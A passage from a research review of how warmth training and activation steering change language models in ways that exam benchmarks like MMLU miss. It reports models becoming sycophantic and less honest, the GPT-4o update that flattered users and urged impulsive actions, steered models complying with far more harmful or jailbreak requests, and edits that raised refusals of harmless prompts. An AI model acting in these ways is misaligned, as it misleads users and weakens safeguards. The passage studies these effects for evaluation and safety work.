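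Honesty was an exception. MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure from a prompt, such as a demand for an article that calls the Moon landing a hoax. Warm training on the matched data lowered the honesty score by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen3 and 13 for DeepSeek. Adaptive training on the same requests gave all three models higher honesty scores than warm training did. The test has only 125 items, but the pattern fits Ibrahim and colleagues' suspicion that constant warmth makes it harder to contradict people.

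Shi and colleagues also put emotional sentences before or after 1,664 questions. The warm models did not become markedly less accurate than the others. The untrained Llama had the largest drop in medical reasoning, from 43% to 29%, and sometimes directed the user to crisis support without answering the question. This does not directly contradict the sadness result, because the researchers used the models trained on matched data, not the ones trained on warm ShareGPT replies.

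### Comparing the two controls

The change under warm training has two parts:

warm − original = (no-tone − original) + (warm − no-tone)

The first part is the effect of training on these conversations, whatever their tone, and the second is the effect of the warm tone. For DeepSeek on TriviaQA, the sum is −5 = −14 + 9, so the warm tone reduced the damage. For Llama, it is −6 = −2 − 4, so the tone accounts for most of the loss. Ibrahim and colleagues can't split their 7.43 points this way because they had no version without the warm tone.

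The cold version is only a partial substitute for a neutral one. It improved the larger Llama's accuracy on plain questions by seven points, so a cold style evidently has effects of its own. Suppose that training on ShareGPT lowers a model's accuracy by four points and learning to be direct raises it by four. The cold model would look unharmed, and all the warm model's losses would seem to come from warmth. Two versions of the same conversations produced very different error rates, so the style of the replies does matter, but this comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a model trained on a neutral version would have lost.

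Shi and colleagues' control shows that training on ShareGPT can harm a model without any added warmth, but only in small models under heavier training. They trained on 15,870 conversations once, while Ibrahim and colleagues trained on 1,617 twice and, for their open models, used half the learning rate. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test also could hardly have detected any worsening in Llama, which already sided with the user 96% of the time before the training.

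Both teams may be right about their own models. GSM8K scores never fell by more than 2.7 points in the Oxford study, so it shows little sign of the broad losses that Shi and colleagues found. For the larger models, the cold control makes warmth the better explanation for at least part of the damage. For small models trained on a lot of mismatched data, the data may cause most of the damage. A no-tone version of the Oxford experiment would settle much of the dispute. The section on evidence for containment discusses such neutral controls further.

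The two explanations have different consequences for the retention check. If warmth causes the harm, errors appear mainly when accuracy conflicts with pleasing the user. Adding more exam questions would not help, because MMLU contains no such conflict. If distribution shift is the cause, the losses are more general, and developers can detect them by running enough ordinary benchmarks. After no-tone training, Qwen3 gained a point on GSM8K but lost 13 on programming and 9 on TruthfulQA, so a developer who ran only GSM8K would have missed the losses.

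The cause of the side effects matters less for judging whether the trait edit is contained. The released model has all the effects of its training, whatever caused them, and both teams found side effects that at least one standard test missed. The cause matters more for fixing the problem, because changing the tone won't help if the conversations caused it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial release had already run into a similar problem. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28 because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the update included adjustments meant to improve the model's default personality. The company's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the new version also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

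The update was broader than a trait edit. It combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had run far more than a knowledge test before the launch:

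| Evaluation | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality, usefulness | Generally good results, including on behavior |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers thought it seemed slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No result reported for this update |
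| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy test for deployment | Not part of the process | None |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but it had not turned any of that work into a launch test. Only the expert testers noticed anything, and some of them worried about the change in tone and style, though they were not explicitly checking for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good scores and the positive user trial, and decided to launch the model.

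OpenAI has not published the scores, so the episode can't show that MMLU in particular stayed level. It does show that a much wider set of checks can miss a change in character when none of them measures it. The fault may even have improved the results of the user trial, since people often like agreement. The company later said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behavior or personality problems block a release, even when the other numbers looked good.

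## Does refusal behavior change while MMLU holds steady?

Developers rarely intend a trait edit to change which requests a model refuses, so refusals are a good place to look for side effects. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, refusal behavior changed a great deal while MMLU scores barely changed. Some edits made models easier to misuse, but in an audit of one steering method, the largest changes were towards more refusal. It is unclear whether a welcome change like this should count against containment.

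### Why researchers recommended preventative steering

Teaching a model new facts can also make it more likely to invent them, because new facts and fabrications are both statements that its earlier training did not support. In September 2025, Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi tested two remedies that use persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as hallucination and sycophancy. One remedy subtracts the hallucination vector whenever the finished model runs. The other, preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning puts less pressure on the weights to produce it.

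They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, and phrased each fact as 20 question-and-answer conversations. They then compared the two remedies at the strengths needed to bring hallucination back to its usual level.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before training on the facts | about 6% |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 93% |
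| Fine-tuned, vector subtracted afterwards | 37% |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 79% |

Preventative steering preserved the model's MMLU score, while subtracting the vector lowered it substantially. In a second experiment, Chen and Arditi used preventative steering while fine-tuning on harmless medical data, and the MMLU score again hardly changed. They concluded that preventative steering was unlikely to hurt performance on clean data, at least as measured by MMLU.

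That is a careful claim about capability, and a good reason to prefer preventative steering to subtraction. But the method also lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 points, a loss that MMLU doesn't measure. Chen and Arditi also didn't test whether the model still refused harmful requests.

### Same MMLU score, very different refusals

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that instills either sycophancy or hallucination. They applied preventative steering during fine-tuning, with coefficients from 0 (no steering) to 3 in steps of 0.25. They tested each version on MMLU and three safety benchmarks: HarmBench, StrongREJECT and the unsafe prompts from XSTest. The safety benchmarks contain requests a model should refuse, and higher scores on them mean that the model helped more often or more fully.

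The clearest result was measured before any steering, in two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that differed only in their fine-tuning data. The version trained on sycophantic replies complied with 20% of HarmBench's harmful requests, and the version trained on hallucinated replies complied with 72%. The audit's percentages are consistent with a set of 159 requests, which would make the counts 32 and 115.

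Every version of this model scored between 69.6% and 70.3% on MMLU, whatever the training data or coefficient. A developer comparing the two unsteered versions on MMLU would therefore have seen a difference of at most 0.7 points, although one complied with more than three times as many harmful requests.

Tang and colleagues measured refusals only in the fine-tuned versions, so the original model's compliance rate is unknown. But the two versions' rates, 20% and 72%, are 52 points apart, so at least one must have moved 26 points or more from the original. If the original complied with 46%, both versions moved by 26 points, and if it complied with less, the hallucination version moved further.

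Sampling error can't explain a gap of 52 points, because the 95% margin on the difference is about 9 points with 159 requests. Each version comes from a single training run, and another run on the same data might give a different rate. But the other two models showed the same pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful compliance was 8% after sycophancy training and 61% after hallucination training, and in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the rates were 48% and 91%.

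Llama is a less clean example because its MMLU scores ranged from 58.0% to 62.9%. They varied by at most 2.1 points within either trait's sweep of coefficients, so the score ranges of the two sweeps can't have overlapped. The choice of training data evidently affected Llama's MMLU score more than the steering did.

### Steering moved refusals more than the trait

The two traits responded very differently to steering. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the strongest steering. Trait expression is a judge's score for how strongly the trait appears in the model's replies. Before steering, it was at least 89% in every version.

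| Model | Trait in the training data | Harmful compliance on HarmBench, no steering | Harmful compliance, coefficient 3 | Trait expression, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
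| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

Hallucination steering lowered harmful compliance by 39 to 85 points but left most of the hallucination in place. Most of the change in refusals came at coefficients of 1.25 or below, where trait expression was still above 96% in all three models. Someone watching only the trait, MMLU and the coherence of the writing would have concluded that steering at these strengths did almost nothing.

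The audit is good evidence that MMLU scores can hold steady despite a large change in refusals, but weaker evidence about successful trait edits. The hallucination edits did not have their intended effect, so a developer would probably have rejected them anyway.

Sycophancy steering suppressed its trait more, at least in Llama and the smaller Qwen model. Tang and colleagues describe its effects on safety as small, which is fair for most of them but not all. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%, while the HarmBench rate did not change and the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%. Whether this edit appeared to make the model less safe, safer, or neither therefore depended on the benchmark.

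The rise for Llama from 8.2% to 11.9% is harder to interpret. It is a 46% relative increase, but only six more harmful answers on 159 requests, and XSTest compliance fell by about two points over the same range. Harmful compliance also fluctuated in Llama's hallucination results, falling to 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25 and returning to 22.0% by 3. With one run per coefficient and no confidence intervals, it is unclear whether steering past a certain strength undoes some of the benefit. The 39-point fall is much too large to dismiss as noise.

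### Does a shift towards safety count against containment?

If a model used to answer 115 harmful requests and now answers seven, that is a side effect, even though most developers would be pleased, because the edit was supposed to change only hallucination. There are practical reasons to define side effects this strictly, and one reason to think this particular edit might have none under that definition.

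A model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones. XSTest was built to detect this problem and includes safe prompts that sound dangerous, but Tang and colleagues used only its unsafe prompts. Their results therefore can't show whether the steered models became better at recognizing harm or just more likely to refuse.

In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to disagree with 66 statements of bad character, such as "I insult people", while an adversary pushed its activations towards agreeing. None of the statements mentioned harmful requests, but the model's compliance with such requests on HarmBench fell almost to zero. Its scores on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA stayed close to the original model's. On a set of harmless prompts that look toxic, refusals rose from 53% to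 66%.

The edited model refuses this kind of harmless question about a quarter more often than before, and its MMLU score doesn't reflect the change. Merzouk and colleagues call the new refusal rate of 66% close to the original, and it is lower than the 99% they found for a rival method with similar protection against harmful requests. They stopped training just before the benchmark scores began to fall, so the flat scores partly reflect that choice.

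Harmful compliance can also fall because the model has lost the ability to write useful answers of any kind. Merzouk and colleagues tried several variants of their training, including one that reversed the answers and taught the model to agree with the bad statements. These variants also eventually reached low harmful compliance, but capability collapsed along the way. In the preventative steering audit, MMLU and coherence scores held steady, so general incompetence is an unlikely explanation there.

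The argument in the edit's favor depends on how the model behaved before fine-tuning, because preventative steering is meant to stop fine-tuning from changing a model in unwanted ways. If the original Qwen2.5-7B complied with 5% of the HarmBench requests, fine-tuning on hallucinated replies raised that by 67 points, while the steered version ended up within a point of the original. Steering would then have made the procedure more contained, at least for refusals. If the original complied with 40%, the steered version would be 36 points away, slightly further than the unsteered one. Tang and colleagues lean towards the first reading and suggest that much of the effect may be repair of damage done by the training data. Running HarmBench on the original model would show which reading is correct.

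The next edit may also not shift refusals in the same direction. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from hallucination made it less safe. At the strongest setting, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, while harmful compliance on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. At a mild setting, both changes were small, with TruthfulQA at 15.6% and AdvBench at 2.2%. The steering was applied while the model ran, not during fine-tuning, and the direction came from a different procedure, so this result doesn't contradict the audit. It suggests that hallucination and refusal are connected inside these models, and that whether an edit makes a model more or less safe depends on the details of the edit. A developer who saw one model become safer would be unwise to count on the same shift in another.

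### Fewer needless refusals, less resistance to manipulation

The risk is easier to foresee when the trait being edited is refusal itself. Goyal and Daumé applied five steering methods to each of four models to reduce needless refusals. One method was designed to preserve proper refusals, and for the other four, the researchers added examples of correctly refused requests to the data that produced the steering direction.

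They then ran MMLU, measured safety on ordinary harmful requests, and repeated the safety test on 2,500 adversarial prompts, which were harmful requests with jailbreaks added. Llama Guard 2, a classifier, scored the replies for harmfulness. The table gives the range of changes across the five methods, in percentage points.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safety on ordinary harmful requests | Safety on adversarial prompts |
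|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | +4 to +10 | −8 to +3 | −10 to +1 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | +4 to +10 | −29 to −1 | −3 to +5 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | +16 to +32 | −8 to +2 | −8 to +1 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | +9 to +18 | −1 to 0 | +4 | −16 to −10 |

The safety score on adversarial prompts fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. In 14 of them, MMLU stayed within three points of the unsteered score while the safety score fell by 9 to 30 points.

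On the larger Llama model, the method designed to protect refusals raised the share of harmless requests answered from 84% to 93%. MMLU fell by one point and safety on ordinary harmful requests fell by three, but safety on adversarial prompts dropped from 55% to 30%. Someone who checked only the first three measures would have judged the edit successful and well contained.

Goyal and Daumé describe the losses on this Llama model as 35% to 55%, but those figures are relative, and the absolute losses are 19 to 30 percentage points. The model was also not very robust to begin with, while the smaller Llama started at 92% and kept at least 77%.

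Their explanation is that manipulative wording makes a harmful request produce activations much like those of a harmless one, so steering that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer the disguised ones. Their plot of these activations is suggestive but doesn't prove that the similarity causes the failures.

MMLU did not hold steady after every edit. Goyal and Daumé found one significant loss, a 29-point drop in Qwen. Two other edits lost 8 points each, which counted as not significant. With 500 questions, the usual margin of error for a difference is about 6 points even without pairing the answers, so those two drops deserved more attention. All three losses came from the method that learns its direction by directly maximizing the probability of the wanted replies. That method was also the least reliable at reducing needless refusals. The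 main result holds without it, since the other methods weakened adversarial safety at least as much on most models.

Steering the models to rely more on a user's document had a similar result. Without a document, the steered models answered questions from memory about as well as before, within seven points in every case. With an irrelevant document, accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points in all 20 combinations. Qwen was right only 25% of the time before steering, and one method reduced that to 1%. Standard tests therefore miss this weakness in behaviors other than refusal too.

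### Other traits also change refusals

Changes in refusals are less expected when an edit targets some other trait. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards or away from nine dispositions, including sycophancy, openness and a survival instinct. They used directions from Panickssery and colleagues' method, then measured harmful compliance on 100 requests from JailbreakBench.

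On plain requests, steering usually changed harmful compliance by less than 15 points. With adversarial prompts, the changes were much larger, ranging from a 50-point fall to a 57-point rise. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made models more compliant, which fits an assistant that is eager to please. Other results had no such intuitive explanation. For example, steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made models refuse more harmful requests.

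Steering the Qwen models towards opposition to LGBTQ rights also sharply increased their refusals of harmless requests, while steering them towards self-awareness reduced these refusals. The first edit lowered compliance with harmful requests too, so it would have looked like an improvement on a safety benchmark alone, even though it made the models more prejudiced and less useful.

Li and colleagues could largely predict these changes from how much a trait's direction overlapped with one associated with refusal. For one kind of adversarial prompt, the correlation between overlap and the change in harmful compliance was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, but the smallest model showed no correlation. Raj found that overlap poorly predicted the size of side effects between pairs of dispositions, so the link may be unusually close for refusals of real harmful requests. Removing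 the overlapping part of a trait's direction before steering reduced the average disturbance by 15% to 25% in the five larger models, which left most of the side effect in place.

Their retention check is less convincing than their refusal results. They describe MMLU as virtually unchanged and use this to argue that loss of ability didn't cause the changes in refusals. That description is reasonable for the two largest Qwen models, whose refusals were especially sensitive to steering, because their MMLU scores moved by at most 3.2 points. But all six steered scores for Llama 2 were 3.6 to 8.5 points below the original's 59.6%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 46.1% unsteered and between 42.9% and 58.4% when steered. The same model scored about 70% after fine-tuning in the preventative steering audit, so much of that variation may come from how the test parsed its answers.

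Gemma's MMLU score was 22.0% both before steering and under every steering condition. Guessing yields 25%, so a score this low can't reveal damage. Each of the four Qwen models also had the same TriviaQA score in every condition, to a tenth of a point. Steering strong enough to change refusals by tens of points would normally change at least a few trivia answers, so it may not have been active during that test.

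### Harmless training data can weaken refusals too

Refusals can change even when nobody is trying to edit a trait. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 everyday requests and replies, after checking by hand that none touched on safety. They translated the data into eight other languages and trained separate versions of the models on each. They tested refusals with 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, in English and in the training language.

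The smallest Gemma model complied with 30.2% of the English requests before training. After training, it complied with 65.5% when trained on the English data, 72.0% on the Portuguese and 76.8% on the Hindi. A gentler training setting raised compliance only to between 36.8% and 44.8%. The smallest Qwen model's compliance fell from 83.2% to 36.5% after training in Hindi, but it also complied with fewer ordinary requests, which suggests the drop reflects damage more than caution.

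Hawkins and colleagues compared these changes with scores on TinyMMLU, a much shorter version of MMLU, and found no consistent relationship. In the smallest Gemma model, the score and harmful compliance tended to rise together. In the smallest Llama model, compliance rose while the score fell, and in three of the other models, compliance mostly fell while the score held or improved. A developer who saw the Gemma score rise would have had no reason to suspect that the model had become much easier to misuse.

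The result also depended on the language of the safety test. After training on Portuguese data, a larger Gemma model generally looked no worse when tested in English, but it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. A retention check that included a refusal test only in English would have missed this.

For trait edits made by fine-tuning, these results don't show how much of a change in refusals comes from the trait and how much from fine-tuning itself. For instance, some of the harmful compliance in Tang and colleagues' hallucination models might also have appeared if the models had been trained on accurate replies. This explanation doesn't apply to the edits that Goyal and Daumé studied or to those that Li and colleagues studied, because neither involved fine-tuning.

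## Do bias, political opinions and social manner change too?

Anthropic found in 2024 that edits too weak to lower a model's MMLU score much could still change its political opinions. Later researchers looked for side effects on moral judgment, flattery and dozens of conversational habits. They found some in every area, though many were probably too small for a user to notice.

### Opinions changed inside the "sweet spot"

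Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet. The company's researchers had already found millions of features, or directions in the model's activations that respond to recognizable subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They chose 29 features related to social bias and politics, and steered the model with each one in turn. They used steering coefficients (which the paper calls "steering factors") from −20 to 20.

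MMLU accuracy was highest at factors between −5 and 5 and fell steeply at more extreme ones. This range, which Anthropic called the "sweet spot", was the same for all 29 features. Scores on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, followed a similar pattern. The researchers then measured bias and opinions only within the sweet spot.

The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a benchmark whose questions often lack the information needed to answer them. Suppose a young applicant and an old one both took a computer test, and one of them failed. The correct answer to who failed is that it can't be determined, so a model that picks the old applicant shows age bias. They measured opinions with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. The table shows some of the changes as the steering factor rose from −5 to 5.

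| Feature | What changed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | +13% |
| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50 points |
| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6 points |
| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9 points |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47 points |
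| Political neutrality | Anti-abortion answers | +18 points |
| Political neutrality | Anti-immigration answers | +24 points |

The anti-abortion feature changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as the immigration feature did, although it did not appear to respond to text about immigration. Anthropic points out that researchers label a feature by the texts that activate it, which need not match what the feature makes the model do. Similarly, strengthening the "gender bias awareness" feature made the model's answers more biased. The link between abortion and immigration makes sense in hindsight, because views on the two issues often go together in American politics, but a developer who checked only the subject in the feature's label would have missed it.

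These figures compare a model steered fully one way with a model steered fully the other way, but a developer starts from an unsteered model, at a factor of 0. If the effect grows evenly with the factor, the anti-abortion feature would add about 11 percentage points to anti-immigration answers from that starting point. That is still enough to matter in a product that people ask about politics.

The age bias result is less certain. Halving it gives a shift of about 6.5%. The researchers estimated each score from only ten sampled answers per question, which they warn made the results noisy. With 29 features and 11 measures of bias or opinion, there were also 319 combinations, so a few surprising results of modest size could easily arise by chance.

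Two features, labeled "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", had a welcome side effect. They tended to lower bias in all nine of BBQ's categories. Raising the second from 0 to 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality feature may have slightly reduced accuracy. If the results hold up, a developer could reduce several kinds of bias with one edit and little harm to the model's knowledge.

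A feature with a neutral-sounding label can still change a model's opinions. The political neutrality feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. An even split is arguably what "neutral" should mean, but a user who had liked the model's earlier answers would still see its politics change.

Anthropic also tried prompting the model to take the desired stance, and in limited tests the side effects on its answers about abortion and immigration were comparable to those of steering. The side effects may therefore come less from the features than from how closely the model associates one opinion with another.

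### Moral judgment changed more than exam scores

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, compared five steering methods on three models with between two and eight billion parameters. They sorted 18 datasets into nine areas of behavior, steered one area at a time and measured what happened in the others. To summarize the side effects, they defined entanglement as

Entanglement = √[ (1/n) Σ (y′_d − y_d)² ]

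Here y_d is the original model's score on dataset d, y′_d is the steered model's score, and n is the number of datasets outside the area being steered. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling, as they can in a retention check. For example, if four scores change by +6, −6, 0 and 0 points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 4.2.

Siu and colleagues tested reasoning with GPQA and ARC-Challenge instead of MMLU. All three are multiple-choice exams, so they serve much the same purpose. The table shows entanglement with three areas, in percentage points, when the researchers steered models to hallucinate less or be less biased. The harmful share is the portion of the squared changes that comes from behavior getting worse.

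| Area measured | Hallucination steering | Harmful share | Bias steering | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 91% | 0.8 | 85% |
| Social behaviors | 4.2 | 62% | 3.7 | 67% |
| Moral judgment | 6.9 | 90% | 3.4 | 93% |

Social behaviors and moral judgment both changed several times as much as reasoning did, so someone who looked only at the exam scores would have greatly underestimated the side effects. The social behaviors are flattering users, favoring the developer's own products, claiming human traits and pretending to be a friend to keep people talking. Moral judgment means choosing the right answer to everyday ethical dilemmas.

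The evidence is stronger for moral judgment than for social behaviors. Each social test had only about 110 prompts, compared with 448 and 500 for the two reasoning tests and 750 for the moral one. At a flip rate of 10%, the standard error is 3.0 points on a social test but only 1.2 points on the moral one. Much of the 4.2-point change in social behaviors could therefore be noise. Another model judged the social replies, and its agreement with human raters was only moderate to good. Siu and colleagues advise treating the social results as trends, not precise measurements.

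The 6.9-point change in moral judgment, or about seven dilemmas in every 100, is much harder to dismiss. It seems large enough to matter in a model that gives advice, and nearly all of the squared change was for the worse. The 6.9-point figure combines three models and five methods, so some edits will have done much less damage and others more.

Hallucination steering also often failed at its task. Siu and colleagues divided each edit's effectiveness, a measure of improvement in the target behavior, by its entanglement. The ratio was below 1 in 13 of the 15 pairings of method and model, and in four of those the target behavior got worse. A developer would probably reject most of these edits before considering side effects. Bias steering did better. Its ratio was above 1 in 13 of 15 pairings, so its 3.4-point change in moral judgment is more relevant to edits that someone might use.

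In a further experiment, the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B towards more moral answers, which raised its moral judgment score by up to 21.2%. Two of the methods that raised the score also made the model more biased.

### A small KL divergence did not rule out side effects

The edits in the table had already passed a filter meant to keep side effects small. For each combination of layer and coefficient, Siu and colleagues measured how much steering changed the model's response to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They used the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities:

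KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) )

In the simplest reading, P(t) is the probability the original model gives token t, Q(t) is the probability the steered model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The researchers rejected any setting with an average divergence above 0.1.

Suppose the original model begins its reply with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time, and steering reverses those figures. The divergence is 0.6 · log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.6), or about 0.08. The edit would still pass if every prompt changed this much, even though the model's most likely answer had reversed.

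The filter has two other limitations. It compares probabilities only for the first token of the reply, so it can miss changes that appear later. It also averages over prompts, so small changes on most prompts can hide a large change on a few. An edit could leave the model's responses to ordinary instructions almost unchanged and still change its answers about politics or ethics.

The filter did help, since hallucination steering without it often had more than twice the entanglement. This supports using KL divergence to screen out disruptive edits, much as *CANS* recommends, but a low divergence is reassuring only for prompts like those the researchers used.

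The political results show why a developer can't test one model and assume that an edit will have the same side effects in another. Siu and colleagues asked models to choose between left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Steering to stop a model from contradicting a text it had been given has no obvious connection to politics, but it made Gemma-2-2B more left-leaning and Llama-3.1-8B more right-leaning, each compared with its own unsteered version. The shifts were especially large without the filter.

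It is unclear how much these shifts would show up in conversation. Llama failed to give a valid option on 67% of the political questions across all the filtered steering runs, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the two options and ignored what the model wrote. The earlier comparisons of letters and written answers showed that a model's preferred option can be a poor predictor of what it writes.

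They also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the kind they wanted to affect. This usually reduced side effects, but Llama still became less moral and far more willing to agree with prejudiced statements after the same kind of hallucination steering. Restricting when an edit applies is sensible but still needs testing.

### Better bias scores can hide a badly aimed edit

Developers sometimes edit models to reduce bias, then use MMLU to check whether anything else changed. *Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with three other ways of reducing bias. It uses steering directions tuned on BBQ for eight kinds of bias, including age, gender and race. Steering affected MMLU scores least of the four methods.

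The MMLU results are useful evidence about knowledge, but the bias results varied a lot between tests. Scores improved by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on CLEAR-Bias and 1% on StereoSet. The small gain on StereoSet suggests that part of the improvement was specific to the kind of question used for tuning. Someone who saw only the BBQ and MMLU results might miss this and conclude that steering had removed much of the bias with little loss of knowledge.

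A bias score can also improve for the wrong reason. Suppose a test offers three completions for a sentence about a nurse: one fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is irrelevant. A model chooses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. An overall score made up for this example multiplies the share of relevant choices by how evenly the model splits them between the two relevant completions, where a perfectly even split counts as 1.

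| | Stereotype | Opposite | Irrelevant | Relevant share | Evenness | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| After the edit | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The edit only removed the irrelevant answers, which raised the overall score by a quarter. But the model's bias toward the stereotype is unchanged, and it now chooses the stereotype more often.

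*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in real models. In models that had received only their initial training, steering away from social stereotypes suppressed them, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and aggregate measures did not show the difference. Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning brings unrelated behaviors closer together inside the model, which would make steering less precise. Most models that people use have been fine-tuned, so the result for fine-tuned models is more relevant to developers.

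Steering can improve a model's results on one test of bias and worsen them on another. When Siu and colleagues steered a Qwen model only on certain prompts to make fewer stereotyped guesses on BBQ, it could become more likely to agree with openly prejudiced statements. A developer needs both results reported separately, because their average could show no change.

Researchers can also run a bias test alongside a retention check when they edit personality. *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of changing the Big Five traits in two small models. It tests reasoning with MMLU, multi-step AI agent tasks with GAIA, and demographic bias with BBQ.

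Worked examples in the prompt changed personality effectively with little loss of capability. Fine-tuning changed it most but made the models worse at tasks, while steering gave competitive results with a lightweight adjustment. Handa and colleagues measure bias separately, so readers don't have to infer it from MMLU scores.

### Steering one habit changed dozens of others

Most of these experiments measured only a handful of side effects that the researchers had thought of in advance. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, listed 67 behaviors and measured how steering one affected all the others. The list covers much of an assistant's manner, such as empathy, humor, calming angry users and asking for clarification, along with habits in coding, teaching and research.

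The researchers used 96 prompts, ranging from "Book me a flight." to a furious complaint about a crashing app. For each behavior, they steered each of three models at five strengths and collected four replies per prompt at each strength, or about 128,000 replies per model. A separate model rated every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors. The researchers then fitted a line to how each rating changed with steering strength and reported the total change across the range.

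Not every behavior responded reliably to steering, so the table counts side effects only from those that did.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviors that researchers could steer | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of a significant side effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant side effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |
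| All tested pairs with an effect above half a point | 2% | 11% | 11% |

Steering one behavior affected between 22 and 33 others on average. As a control, Ong and colleagues steered the model in random directions, which changed ratings by only about 0.007 points even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The control was small, but the typical significant effect was about 30 times larger than this change, so the side effects are unlikely to come from disturbing the model in any direction at all.

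The researchers limited the steering strength by checking the text for heavy repetition and a large rise in perplexity, not by using MMLU or another knowledge test. Their results therefore show how widely an edit's effects can spread while the writing stays fluent, but not whether the model's knowledge stayed the same.

About 64% of the variation in the side effects fell along a single scale from terse to elaborate. For example, a model steered to take more initiative also gave more examples, built up its explanations more gradually, and wrote less punchily. Differences in reply length explained at most 19% of the variation, so the models changed what they said as well as how much.

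Many people would not count all of these changes as damage. Steering Gemma-3-4B to use more analogies raised its rating for simplicity for beginners by 0.89 points, which would probably please a developer who wanted analogies. An edit for clearer explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, and it is less obvious that someone who asks for clearer explanations also wants a model that volunteers advice. Whether either change is a side effect depends, as with agreeableness, on how broadly the trait is defined.

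These effect sizes need the same correction as Anthropic's, because they cover the full range from steering against a behavior to steering towards it. A median effect of 0.25 points would be about 0.12 points for a developer who starts with the ordinary model and steers one way. Few users would notice that in a single reply. It would matter more across millions of conversations if the behavior was safety-related, such as recognizing when a user needs emergency help.

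Effects above half a point are a better reason for concern. Each steered behavior had about seven of them in the two larger models, compared with one or two in the smallest. These effects still depend on a model's ratings. One of the researchers rated replies for 15 of the most important behaviors without seeing the model's scores. The researcher's and the model's rankings agreed well enough to meet the study's standard for only four behaviors, including empathy. A second judging model agreed closely with the first, which shows that the ratings are consistent but not that people would share them.

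### Can developers predict which behaviors will change?

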